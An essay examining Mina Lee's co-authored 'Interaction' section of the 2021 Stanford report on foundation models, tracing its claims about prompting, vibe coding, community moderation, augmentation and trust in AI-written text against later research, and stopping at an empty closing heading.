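# Mina Lee's contribution to the 2021 Stanford report on foundation models

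## The 2021 report and Mina Lee's part in it

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, is a report of about 200 pages on AI models that one organization trains at great expense and many others then put to their own uses. More than a hundred authors at Stanford University published it in August 2021. Mina Lee, then a doctoral student in computer science there, wrote section 2.5, "Interaction", with five co-authors. The section deals with how such models will change the work of people who build AI products and the experience of people who use them.

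The report traces its origins to March 2021, when students, faculty and researchers at Stanford formed an informal community around foundation models. Some of them did AI research, while others wanted to apply the models in healthcare or law, or had questions about ethics and economics. In their discussions they kept finding gaps in what they knew about each other's subjects, such as how the technology worked or how companies developed it, and the existing literature covered these subjects only in part. They wrote the report to try to cover the whole subject in one place, and they describe the way they wrote it as an experiment.

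The community also became the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Stanford HAI announced the center with Percy Liang, an associate professor of computer science, as director. Its task was to develop open tools and rigorous principles for training and evaluating the models, so that a more diverse set of people could criticize and improve them. VentureBeat reported that the center had roughly 160 students, faculty and researchers.

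The report has 26 sections in four parts: six on capabilities, three on applications (healthcare, law and education), eleven on technology and six on society. "Interaction" is section 2.5, in the capabilities part, after language, vision, robotics, and reasoning and search. It is slightly out of place there because it is mostly about what people can do with a model, and the sections around it are mostly about what a model can do. Evaluation, meaning how researchers measure models, has its own section in the technology part.

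### What a foundation model is

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data at scale and can be adapted to a wide range of specific uses, called "downstream" tasks. Their examples are BERT and GPT-3, which work with language, and CLIP, which works with images and text.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, for example, on a very large amount of text to predict the next word from the words before it. At each step, the model guesses the hidden next word, and the training program compares the guess with the real word and adjusts the model slightly. This is called self-supervision, and nobody has to label the text by hand because the text already contains the answers. After enough training, a model will tend to continue "The sandwich contains peanut" with "butter and jelly", an example from the report's section on the philosophy of understanding. GPT-3 has 175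 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the end of training it is a language model, which takes text in and produces text that continues or answers it, but it is not yet a product for anyone in particular.

Adaptation makes the trained model useful for a particular task. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, where a developer changes its parameters by training it further on examples of the task, such as a few thousand letters with their summaries. The other is to give it a prompt, which is text that tells the model what to do, such as "Summarize this letter in one sentence" followed by the letter. Prompting leaves the parameters unchanged. According to the report, GPT-3 did "a passable job" on a wide range of tasks when prompted, including many that OpenAI had never explicitly trained it to do.

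The report also uses "adaptation" in a wider sense that matters more for section 2.5. For a company releasing a product, adapting the model means building a whole system around it, which might include rules that restrict the output, a second model that catches toxic text, or a check of the answers against relevant documents. A model that can produce toxic text might be tolerable in a product with good precautions, so people who didn't train the model bear a fair share of the responsibility.

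A central term in the report is emergence, which means that a system behaves in ways its makers did not explicitly build in. The report describes the history of AI since the 1990s as a steady increase in emergence. With machine learning, programmers stopped specifying how to do a task and had an algorithm infer this from examples. With deep learning, from about 2010, training also produced the useful features of an image or a sentence, which experts had previously designed by hand. GPT-3, more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, could then take on a new task given only a prompt. OpenAI had not specifically trained it to do this, and according to the report, nobody had anticipated the ability.

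Homogenization means that more and more applications share the same few components. Many applications first came to share a learning algorithm, then a network architecture, and with foundation models they share the model itself. By 2021 almost all of the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT, RoBERTa, BART and T5. This is efficient because an improvement to one of those models can benefit everything that depends on it, but flaws spread the same way. Emergence and homogenization also make each other worse. When abilities emerge instead of being designed, nobody has a good list of the flaws, and developers may copy them into hundreds of products before anyone finds them. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* calls aggressive homogenization under these conditions "risky business", which seems fair.

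*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* describes the effects on society through a chain of five stages: people create data, someone curates it into datasets, someone trains the model, someone adapts it, and someone deploys the result to people. Section 2.5 covers the last two stages. The report repeatedly notes that it is easier to reason about the social impact of a specific system with specific users than about the impact of a model that could be adapted for almost any use, and section 2.5 is one of the places where it discusses specific systems and users.

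The definition gives no figure for how broad the data or how large the scale must be. On the center's page for the report, Bommasani and colleagues add that the training generally uses self-supervision. The philosophy section describes self-supervision as the one characteristic that all foundation models share, though it also states that no precise technical definition exists. These differences matter little for section 2.5, since GPT-3 qualifies under any of these versions.

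### The dispute over the name

The term "foundation model" was new and immediately drew criticism. Stanford CRFM's *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"* (2021) collected responses from other scholars. In October 2021, Bommasani and Liang addressed two concerns about the name in *Reflections on Foundation Models*. The first concern was that it presents these models as the foundations of AI as a whole. They replied that a foundation is unfinished by itself and can be badly built, and that they had deliberately avoided "foundational" because it implies fundamental principles. The second concern was that a new term for what were mostly large language models could obscure existing criticism of those models. They agreed that this risk was real, but argued that "large language model" excludes models of images or proteins, and that a known flaw becomes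 more serious once other people build on a model that has it.

The second answer is better. People will hear "foundation" as praise whatever its inventors intended. Bommasani and Liang admit that not everyone in the center liked the name, even after several weeks of debate and a tournament between candidates, which included "polymodel" and "pluripotent model". Lee is among the sixteen people they thank for comments on the post. Lee was therefore close to the discussion, but they don't say in the thanks what the comments were.

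### Who wrote section 2.5

The author line of section 2.5 lists Joon Sung Park, Chris Donahue, Mina Lee, Siddharth Karamcheti, Dorsa Sadigh and Michael S. Bernstein. According to the "Author Contributions" note in the introduction, a subset of the report's authors wrote each section, and their names appear at its beginning. Many discussions ran across several sections, so the actual contributions to any one section "generally came from a broader set". Liang started the project and conceived its framing and structure, Liang and Rishi Bommasani led the writing and gave guidance on individual sections, and Drew Hudson made all the figures. The note also includes a warning that not every author holds every view in the report.

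This shows that Lee and five colleagues co-wrote section 2.5 and put their names to its claims, but not whether Lee wrote, proposed or argued any particular sentence in it. The order of the names does not help much, as it is not alphabetical and the note does not explain it.

Matching passages in section 2.5 to people's specialties gives only a guess about who wrote them, though the guess might well be right. For example, the section makes a point about robotics tools that fail users with different abilities, and cites a 2021 paper by Karamcheti, who also co-wrote the robotics section. This might suggest that Karamcheti wrote that passage and that Lee wrote the ones about writing tools. But co-authors often cite each other's papers, and six people who discuss a draft together will rewrite each other's sentences. The "Lee et al. 2019" cited in section 2.5 has a different Lee as its first author,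 and is a paper on WeBuildAI, a system that lets members of a community help design an algorithm.

The center's citation rules make individual authors even harder to identify. Bommasani and colleagues ask readers to cite a single section as "Bommasani et al., 2021" plus the section number, so a reader who sees section 2.5 cited in another paper won't see the names Park, Lee or Bernstein without opening the report.

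Besides section 2.5, Lee co-wrote section 5.5, "Economics", with Zanele Munyikwa and Erik Brynjolfsson, and so appears on at least two of the report's 26 author lines. The economics section is short and covers productivity, wage inequality and the ownership of models and data. It refers readers to section 2.5 several times, for instance on how people might create new forms of art together with a model. Lee is the only person named as an author of both sections and is therefore the most likely to have connected them, although the report has cross-references throughout and the people who coordinated the writing could have added these too.

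### Lee in 2021 and now

According to Lee's CV, Lee earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering from Korea University in 2016 and was a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford from 2017 to 2023. Lee's adviser was Percy Liang, who directed the center and initiated the report. If an idea in section 2.5 resembles Lee's later work, it may have come from Lee, from one of the five co-authors, or from Liang.

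Lee's research was about writing with language models. An Innovators Under 35 profile from the final year of Lee's doctorate lists an autocomplete system, a thesaurus that takes a word's context into account, and a general text editor with suggestions. It also describes Lee as measuring how such models change the way people write. The profile is later than the report, so it is a better guide to Lee's later work than to what Lee was doing in August 2021. The title of Lee's thesis, *Designing and Evaluating Language Models for Human Interaction*, combines the subject of section 2.5 with the question of how to evaluate models. Lee and colleagues addressed that question in HALIE, an evaluation framework they published in 2022.

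It was also a practical line of research for a university. The report's introduction complains that most academics could no longer train models of this size, and that OpenAI gave only a limited pool of people access to GPT-3, through a programming interface and without releasing the model itself. A researcher studying what happens when people write with a language model needs access to the model but doesn't need to train it.

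After Stanford, Lee spent 2023 and 2024 as a postdoctoral researcher in computational social science at Microsoft Research. Lee is now an assistant professor of computer science and data science at the University of Chicago and leads a group there called AI & Me. According to Lee's page, the group studies how AI is changing the way people write, read and think.

### The text of 2021 and the text of 2022

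The July 2022 revision of the report changed at least the references in both of Lee's sections, since each cites a paper from 2022. Section 2.5 cites one by Lee and colleagues on collaborative writing. Section 5.5 cites one by Brynjolfsson on "the Turing Trap", a situation in which wealth and power collect in few hands and everyone else loses the means to improve their position.

It is harder to tell from the references alone how much else changed, but there is some evidence that the revision was light. In their October 2021 post, Bommasani and Liang quote a sentence from the introduction about "the furious pace of technological progress", and that sentence is unchanged in the 2022 version. The six people who wrote section 2.5 could still have revised their own text more heavily than the introduction was revised. This matters for any claim that the section anticipated later research, because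 a passage from the revised text shows what the six were willing to publish by July 2022, and only probably what they thought in August 2021. A passage added in the revision would be at most a few months older than HALIE, and by then Lee already had a paper out on people writing with a language model.

The section's main claim, at least, seems unchanged. The summary of section 2.5 on the center's page for the report matches the one in the revised text word for word. Both say that foundation models lower the threshold for building AI applications, making it easier to get started, and raise the ceiling for new kinds of user interaction.

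## How foundation models change the work of application developers

Since long before GPT-3, designers have rarely known in advance what users need, so they build a rough version, let people try it, and change it, often many times. Having to train an AI model for one specific task slows this process. Suppose a clinic wants a tool that marks urgent letters from patients. Someone has to label thousands of letters and train a model before the receptionists can try it. If they then say they mostly need to know which doctor should answer, the labels are useless. Joon Sung Park, Lee and their co-authors therefore see a conflict between quick prototyping and the data, computing power and skill that a strong task-specific model needs.

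Some older tools avoided this conflict. The report cites two, Crayon and Regroup, from interactive machine learning, in which a person corrects a small model and sees the effect right away. But these tools did narrow jobs, and a product that had to handle free text usually needed a larger model.

AI also makes it hard to guess what a product will do. An ordinary button does the same thing every time, so a designer can draw the screen that follows it. A model that writes text can produce a vast range of answers, some of them wrong, so people struggle to form a mental model of what it will do and when it will fail.

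### Threshold and ceiling

The terms "threshold" and "ceiling" in the claim come from *Past, present, and future of user interface software tools* (Myers, Hudson and Pausch, 2000), which reviews why some tools for building interfaces succeeded and others failed. The threshold is how hard a tool is to learn, and the ceiling is how much people can do with it. Course slides from Penn HCI give Photoshop as an example of a tool with a high ceiling and a high threshold, because people have to learn a lot before they can use it well.

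A tool can lower the threshold for getting started without raising the ceiling on what people can do with it. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of tool for filtering comments on social media. Reddit's AutoMod lets moderators write very flexible rules, but only in a technical notation that most people can't read. Other tools have ready-made filters for categories such as racism, with a setting for strictness. Anyone can use these, but they don't help someone whose idea of racism differs from the platform's.

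Foundation models are supposed to improve both the threshold and the ceiling. Developers can give instructions in ordinary language instead of collecting data and training a model, which lowers the threshold, perhaps enough for people with no background in machine learning to make a prototype. The models also generate text and images, so developers can offer kinds of interaction they couldn't before, which raises the ceiling. In the clinic, a prompt that sorts letters into urgent and not urgent only lowers the threshold, since a trained model could already do that, while a tool that drafts a reply in the patient's own language raises the ceiling.

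Wang and colleagues tested the claim about the threshold with 37 social media users who were not programmers. Each participant first marked 100 YouTube comments as wanted or unwanted, so the researchers could score each filter against that person's preferences. Participants then had up to 15 minutes to build a filter with each of three systems, in random order. In one they labeled examples, in another they wrote rules, and in the third they wrote a prompt for a language model. Prompting generally produced better filters sooner, mainly because these filters caught more unwanted comments.

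This is good evidence that prompting helps people make a first version faster, but weaker evidence that it helps them improve it, because the filters made by prompting often stopped improving within five minutes. Some participants pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged, or wrote prompts that looked like rules. Participants who knew what they disliked but couldn't put it into words found labeling easiest.

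### Why prompts are hard to get right

Park, Lee and their co-authors expected such problems. They warn that the generality of foundation models can make them even less predictable than a model built for one job, so the benefit depends on making them manageable for developers. They suggest fine-tuning, more careful wording of prompts, calibration (correcting a model's bias toward certain answers), or an interface prepared in advance for a single task. Myers and colleagues had listed predictability, along with threshold and ceiling, as a criterion for judging tools.

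Early studies of prompting supported the warning. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched people who were not AI experts try to improve a chatbot by changing its prompt. Participants changed the prompt to fix a bad reply, but often didn't check whether the change had made other replies worse. Many also expected the model to take instructions the way a person would.

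Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*. The 120 beginning programmers they studied struggled to write and edit prompts, even for problems at their own level. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a study of an AI assistant for software help, participants had poor mental models of the assistant. One thought it worked like a search engine, and only two of the 16 got the answers they wanted by breaking the task into steps.

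The models in these studies are now old, and people may fail less often with current ones. But *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of research on prompting, still describes it as common for the same prompt to get different answers on different attempts, and for a slight rewording to change the output.

This makes "threshold" ambiguous here. Writing a first prompt takes almost no learning, but writing one that works reliably for other people takes quite a lot. The argument in section 2.5 is convincing for prototypes, where a bad answer does little harm and the designer may even learn something from it. For finished products, the argument depends much more on the remedies.

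### Building software by describing it

Section 2.5 also includes a more ambitious prediction, that a business owner might describe a product in simple terms and get a full website. By 2025 this was called vibe coding, which means building software by telling a language model what the software should do. Some people use the term only when the person never reviews the code.

The ambition behind vibe coding is much older than the name. According to *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), the programming language COBOL was already meant to be an English-language system for "non-professional programmers". The paper also cites a claim by the chief executive of Replit, which sells a vibe coding tool, that 75% of its users never write a line of code. Replit has an obvious interest in that number, which also doesn't measure how many of those users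 ended up with something that worked. The finding in the paper's title is more informative. If writing skill and achievement in computer science both predict how well people do at vibe coding, then describing software is a skill of its own, and knowing how computers work still helps.

At first, researchers mostly studied people who could already program. *Vibe coding* (2025) concluded that expertise was essential, but it used videos of experienced programmers only. In the interviews and online posts examined in *Good Vibrations?* (2025), vibe coders praised the easier start for people without training, but had trouble saying exactly what they wanted because ordinary language is imprecise. *Can you feel the vibes?* (December 2025), on novice programmers, still described empirical research as scarce.

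The more recent accounts are encouraging but limited. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) offers guidance to clinicians who want to build their own software, and mentions medical educators without programming experience who made interactive simulations. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) is close to what Park, Lee and their co-authors had in mind. Its author needed an app for managing school trips at work, wrote a specification in Romanian, and had Google's tool build the app from it. The tool made significant mistakes, and the author tested the app and corrected the bugs. The author had also completed an online course on Google's AI tools, making more than 20 other things with them, but that is still far less training than a programmer gets. This is only one self-reported success, however, and people who abandon such projects seldom write case studies about them.

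### More code, fewer products

Whether easier building leads to more finished products is a separate question. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up an AI tool with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and together they raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 180%. The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, meaning packaged versions of the software, by only 30%. (The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish a release themselves.)

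Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the "elasticity of substitution" between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. The measure is zero when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and above one when either can largely replace the other. At 0.25, a lot of extra code is worth little unless people also spend more time on it. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood quotes their explanation that developers "must still test, polish, and iterate toward market fit".

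The developers in this study were already active on GitHub, so it mostly measures how AI affects people who had already crossed the threshold and doesn't test the threshold directly. Agents that work alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. But the least active had averaged 0.4 commits a week, so their increase was less than one extra commit a week.

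App stores provide better evidence. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. One would expect this if the threshold for building apps fell and little else changed, so that many more apps reached the store but people used new apps no more than before.

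An app with few ratings isn't necessarily a failure, however. The school-trips app only has to suit its author and a few colleagues, and Demirer et al. don't cover software that organizations build for internal use. Their GitHub estimates also end in December 2025, shortly after a new model sharply increased one tool's effect, so the gap may have narrowed since.

### The community that writes its own rule

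If building applications becomes easy enough, end users can do it themselves, and the distinction between them and developers becomes less clear. Park, Lee and their co-authors call the existing distinction rigid, because few end users have the data, computing power and expertise to make a model that suits them. Their main example is moderating online communities. A model that finds problematic comments for one community may fail in another. A Reddit community for adult content will tolerate more than most, while a science community might reject a harmless personal story because no research backs it up.

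With a foundation model, the science community could write its own rule, such as "Remove comments that support a scientific claim only with personal experience." For each new comment, a program would give the model a prompt containing the rule and the comment, ask whether the comment breaks the rule, and hide it if the answer is yes. The members could add a few example comments with the right answers (a few-shot prompt) or rely on the description alone (a zero-shot prompt). They could change the rule by editing the sentence.

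The community has still only adapted a model that somebody else trained. This blurs the line between application developers and end users, but the companies that train foundation models remain separate from both. One practical consequence, which Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) point out in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, is that the instructions of the model's maker take priority over a moderation prompt if the two conflict.

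The idea became a product in 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that labels posts according to a written policy. It is less clear how well such models handle local rules. In experiments on Reddit communities, *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found only moderate accuracy, and the models struggled with rules specific to one community. Section 2.5 proposes the method for exactly these rules. Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty comes from the rules themselves.

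*Botender* (Kuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates test cases for a community's bot, so that members can see what a prompt does before they vote on it. For example, a bot told to remind people to be kind when they use swear words might scold someone for the compliment "you crushed the project, you badass!" Six communities on the chat platform Discord used Botender for five days and put 69 tasks into effect without writing code. Of the 31 participants who answered the final survey, 30 wanted to continue using it.

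So groups can write workable prompts together, at least when software shows them the consequences. But the stakes were low compared with deleting people's comments. Many of the tasks were jokes, greetings or answers to common questions, and one moderation task had the bot respond to angry messages like a cowboy calming a horse.

Park, Lee and their co-authors mention only in parentheses that a community could misuse this power to silence some of its members, but the risk deserves more attention. A rule against "stirring up conflict" could remove every complaint about the moderators within seconds, whereas a volunteer previously had to read each one and decide to delete it. Voting helps against a lone troublemaker, and a Botender participant praised it for that reason, but it doesn't protect a minority that the majority wants to remove. Neumann and colleagues add that moderators may keep their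 prompts secret so that people can't get around them, and the silenced members then couldn't see which rule had removed their comments. These researchers want models only to assist human moderators, because members need someone who can hear an appeal and take responsibility for the decision.

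## What the report says about the people who use AI applications

Most people will either use a foundation model inside a product that somebody else built or receive something that a model wrote. Park, Lee and their co-authors count both groups as end users, because their definition includes anyone an application affects. A patient who gets an email drafted by a clinic's AI assistant is therefore an end user, perhaps without knowing that the assistant exists.

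Park, Lee and their co-authors give fairly conservative advice about end users. They think the principles designers already had for AI products before GPT-3 should and will continue to apply. The recommendation is easier to accept than the prediction, because companies don't have to follow good design advice.

### Drafting an email and sending it

Augmentation means designing a tool to extend what a person can do instead of replacing the person. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined it as increasing people's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. One of his examples is an imaginary typewriter with a pen-like reader. The writer sweeps the reader over passages from old drafts, and the machine retypes them in the new order. Engelbart expected this to save typing and, more importantly, to let writers put thoughts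 down in any order and cope with more complicated material, because they could easily rearrange their drafts.

Engelbart also divided the writing of a memo into planning, developing the subject matter, composing, producing the copy and distributing it, plus an "executive" ability to decide which of these to do when. An email assistant that drafts a reply on request does most of the composing. One that sends replies unasked also handles the distribution and the executive decisions, so the person no longer controls what goes out under their name. Designers call this control agency. Augmentation and agency usually go together, but not always. If an assistant correctly answers 200 emails overnight, its owner gets far more done without choosing any of the answers.

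Researchers were already arguing in the 1990s about how much software should do unasked. Shneiderman and Maes debated the question at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users point at things on the screen, see the result at once and can undo it. He argued that this keeps users in control, so they are willing to take responsibility for their actions. Maes defended agents, programs that learn a person's interests and act on them while the person does something else. She thought people had so much to keep track of that they would have to delegate, as they do to a travel agent.

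During one debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Someone was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all the pictures came out blurred because it had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman partly blamed himself for not explaining the camera, and also blamed the photographer and the manufacturer.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz tried to combine the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the software can start an action, so the software needs a way to decide when it should. Horvitz's example, LookOut, scanned the email a user was reading and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

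Whether the software should act depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, *b* the benefit of taking it if they do, and *c* the harm of taking it if they don't. The expected benefit is *pb* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*c*, so the software should act when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). Suppose a wanted draft gains 4 points and an unwanted one loses 1, because the user only has to delete it. The assistant should then write a draft whenever the probability is above 20%. If sending an email unasked also gains 4 points but a wrong email loses 36, the probability has to be above 90%.

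### Asking people what they value

The formula doesn't specify who decides how bad a wrong email is, and a patient may judge this very differently from a receptionist. Park, Lee and their co-authors want designers to ask the people concerned directly, through participatory design and value-sensitive design.

In participatory design, the people a product will affect share decision-making power with its designers. Patients and receptionists would help decide which emails the assistant may send by itself. In value-sensitive design, the designers find out what people care about and then make the trade-offs themselves. They might learn from interviews that patients want a doctor to read any email containing bad news, and build in that check. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) notes that value-sensitive design particularly emphasizes ethical values, including those of people the product affects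 only indirectly.

The report's example of participatory design is *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019; this is Min Kyung Lee, not Mina Lee). *WeBuildAI* describes work with a charity that takes donated food to organizations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each built a small computer model of how they would assign donations. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule turned the rankings into points and added them up. On past data, the resulting algorithm distributed food more equitably than the charity's human dispatchers had, and no less efficiently.

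On value-sensitive design, the report cites *Keeping Community in the Loop* (2020), by Smith, Yu and colleagues. They interviewed 16 people about ORES, a system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits, and found five values that the different groups shared, including that human judgment should have the final say. They also explain why accuracy isn't enough. Wikipedia's automated tools removed bad edits efficiently, but newcomers "left in droves" when the tools rudely reverted their first edits.

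ORES and the food algorithm each had a narrow task, so people could say fairly precisely what they wanted from it. This is harder with a foundation model because nobody knows everything it will do. Park, Lee and their co-authors worry that a model may surprise a community by producing text with views that go against the community's goals. Worse, it may draw on biased associations without anyone noticing. For example, the clinic's assistant might write more curtly to patients who make spelling mistakes, though no single email would look wrong.

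The report concludes that the group that uses the model bears a large burden, because it has to monitor the model's behavior and correct it as far as possible. The report doesn't discuss whether the group can do this. The receptionists would have to compare hundreds of emails to find the pattern, and they have much less time and expertise than the company that trained the model.

### Trust when a model writes the email

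Park, Lee and their co-authors then list questions they don't try to answer, such as what happens to trust, credibility and identity when people know that the sender of an email may not have written it.

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most evidence. In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. One of three AI models then wrote another version of each paragraph from the writer's paragraph, bullet points or just a numerical rating of the proposal, and the writer could edit the result. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI.

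AI help changed how readers saw writers on all 29 measures. Writers seemed more confident (by 7.8 points out of 100) and more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points). They also seemed richer and better educated, and the odds that readers took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. In a further experiment with 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI had distorted more.

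Writers objected to many of these changes when the researchers asked about them in general. But they edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Warning them about the distortions made no reliable difference. This is evidence against the idea that users will monitor a model, since these writers only had to check one paragraph about their own opinion. They had little at stake, though, and might take more care with an email to their boss.

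These readers didn't know who had used AI, but the question in section 2.5 is about people who know or suspect that someone has. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), Nakano, Takezawa and Matulic told readers how much AI had contributed to a text. Across 990 evaluations by 261 participants, this generally made the author seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. The drop was largest in social and interpersonal writing, and smaller among participants who knew more about AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 other experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust.

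*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a conflicting result from an experiment in which labeling texts as AI-generated did not significantly affect how credible people found them. But that experiment measured whether people believed the content, and someone can believe an apology is accurate and still resent that a machine wrote it.

Trust usually falls when people learn that AI helped with a personal message and may rise when they don't know, which gives senders a reason not to disclose it. It is less clear what happens once everyone suspects everyone else of using AI. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the loss of trust appears when readers believe that some texts come from AI and others don't, so it might fade if nearly all emails came from AI. These experiments also provide little evidence about colleagues who have written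 to each other for years.

### Who owns the text

Park, Lee and their co-authors also ask who will count as the author of generated text, and how people might misuse the resulting confusion about responsibility. They refer readers to section 5.5, but that section discusses who owns models and data, not who owns the text. The report's section on law is more useful, explaining that US copyright law did not recognize computer programs as authors and that some scholars thought the program's creator and its user might both have a claim.

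Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, studied whether people feel that a text is theirs. Each of their 176 participants wrote an email without AI, a proposal with ordinary AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from a "coach" called Emma. The suggestions were at most one sentence long and appeared only on request. On a seven-point scale, participants' sense of ownership was still about 1.0 point lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter.

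For half of the participants, the software adapted its suggestions to a sample of their writing. This restored about 0.43 points, even though these participants used more of the suggested text. It seems people can feel more like the author while writing less, at least if the suggestions sound like them. A weakness of the design is that the unassisted task was always the email, so some of the difference may come from the kind of text.

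*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Draxler and colleagues in which writers felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) adds that they claimed authorship more readily when the help came from an AI than when it came from a person. This is close to the misuse that Park, Lee and their co-authors feared, because someone who takes credit for a text without feeling that it is theirs may not check it carefully. Experiments like these can't settle who should own the text, which depends on the law and the customs of each profession.

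### Work, language and a repetition of the past

The question about long-term effects on work, language and culture is the furthest from being answered. The GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues measured what programmers produced, but not how their jobs will change over a career.

Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Writers who had seemed unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. As a result, the standard deviation of perceived confidence, a measure of how much writers differ, fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

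*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes a much larger analysis of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. The randomized trials in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) suggest that the models can change the content too, since they influenced the views people expressed. Some measurements of uniformity may be unreliable. One common method converts texts into lists of numbers and compares the lists, but according to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), it mainly measures the length of the texts.

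AI help seems to make texts more alike, at least in style. It may take decades to find out whether people will also write more alike without it, or whether local ways of writing will disappear.

Park, Lee and their co-authors also ask how to avoid a future that repeats the past. Models learn from observed data, which doesn't necessarily reveal causes. Suppose a company's old emails show managers giving the big projects mostly to men. A model could learn this pattern without any information about why the managers did it or how women would have done in the same role, and then repeat it when a manager asks for a suggested project leader. But knowing the causes wouldn't be enough, because people could use that knowledge to keep things as they are.

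Blodgett and Madaio (2021), in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, describe a more specific way this could happen. They cite a finding that the filter for one large collection of web text disproportionately removed text in dialects such as African American English. If a model trained on such a collection gives students feedback on their essays, the students may start to write in the style it favors. Each step is plausible, but Blodgett and Madaio present the effect on students as a risk and did not measure it.

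### Who has power over the model

Asking users about their values may achieve little if a few companies have already made the most important choices. Blodgett and Madaio make this objection, though they are responding to the report's section on education and don't mention section 2.5. They argue that teachers and students will mostly get to use a model after its training or fine-tuning, and will have little influence on its tasks, data or evaluation, because only large organizations can afford the training. They add that this is true of AI more generally. In the clinic, patients could help decide which emails the assistant may send, but not what text the model learned from.

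The report's answer is that communities can adapt the model, for instance by writing their own moderation rule. This gives them real power, but only over behavior that adaptation can change. Röttger and colleagues tried to stop the models from making writers' opinions seem more extreme. Adding a 113-word instruction to the prompt did not significantly help. Generating several versions of a paragraph and having another model choose among them did help, but writers accepted those choices less often. The researchers had also trained that second model on 2.9 million ratings they had collected themselves, which few volunteer moderators could do.

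*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 papers on "participatory AI" and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the key design decisions. So even if every community could afford to train its own model, its members might still have little influence.

Bommasani and Liang thank Blodgett and Madaio for their commentary and largely concede the point about training. They write that development is "fairly closed off" and limited to a few actors with large resources, and they want wider access and less centralization.

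### Lee's section on economics

In Section 5.5, Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson treat this centralization as an economic problem. They compare foundation models to the steam engine and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and led to many further inventions. The models could raise productivity (output per unit of input) by letting a company employ fewer copywriters or a programmer write more code in the same time. About 13% of US occupations have a primary task related to writing, and together they pay more than $675 billion a year in wages. If the models also help people invent things, productivity could keep growing faster instead of rising just once.

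But no economic law guarantees that everyone will benefit. Technology that substitutes for workers tends to lower demand for them and therefore their wages, while technology that complements workers or creates new tasks tends to raise demand. The airplane, for example, created the job of airline pilot. Who benefits also depends on who owns the technology. Munyikwa, Lee and Brynjolfsson expect large companies to stay well ahead of open projects such as EleutherAI because training takes so much data and computing power. That lead could concentrate income and decision-making power.

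Section 5.5 predicts that the models will augment people in many creative settings rather than replace them, because in 2021 the models still had significant limitations when they worked alone on open-ended tasks. This argument for augmentation becomes less convincing as the models improve. Section 2.5 makes a stronger one, that designers should aim for augmentation however good the model is. Section 5.5 also says that the outcome depends on the choices of managers, policymakers and others.

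## How far the interaction section anticipates HALIE

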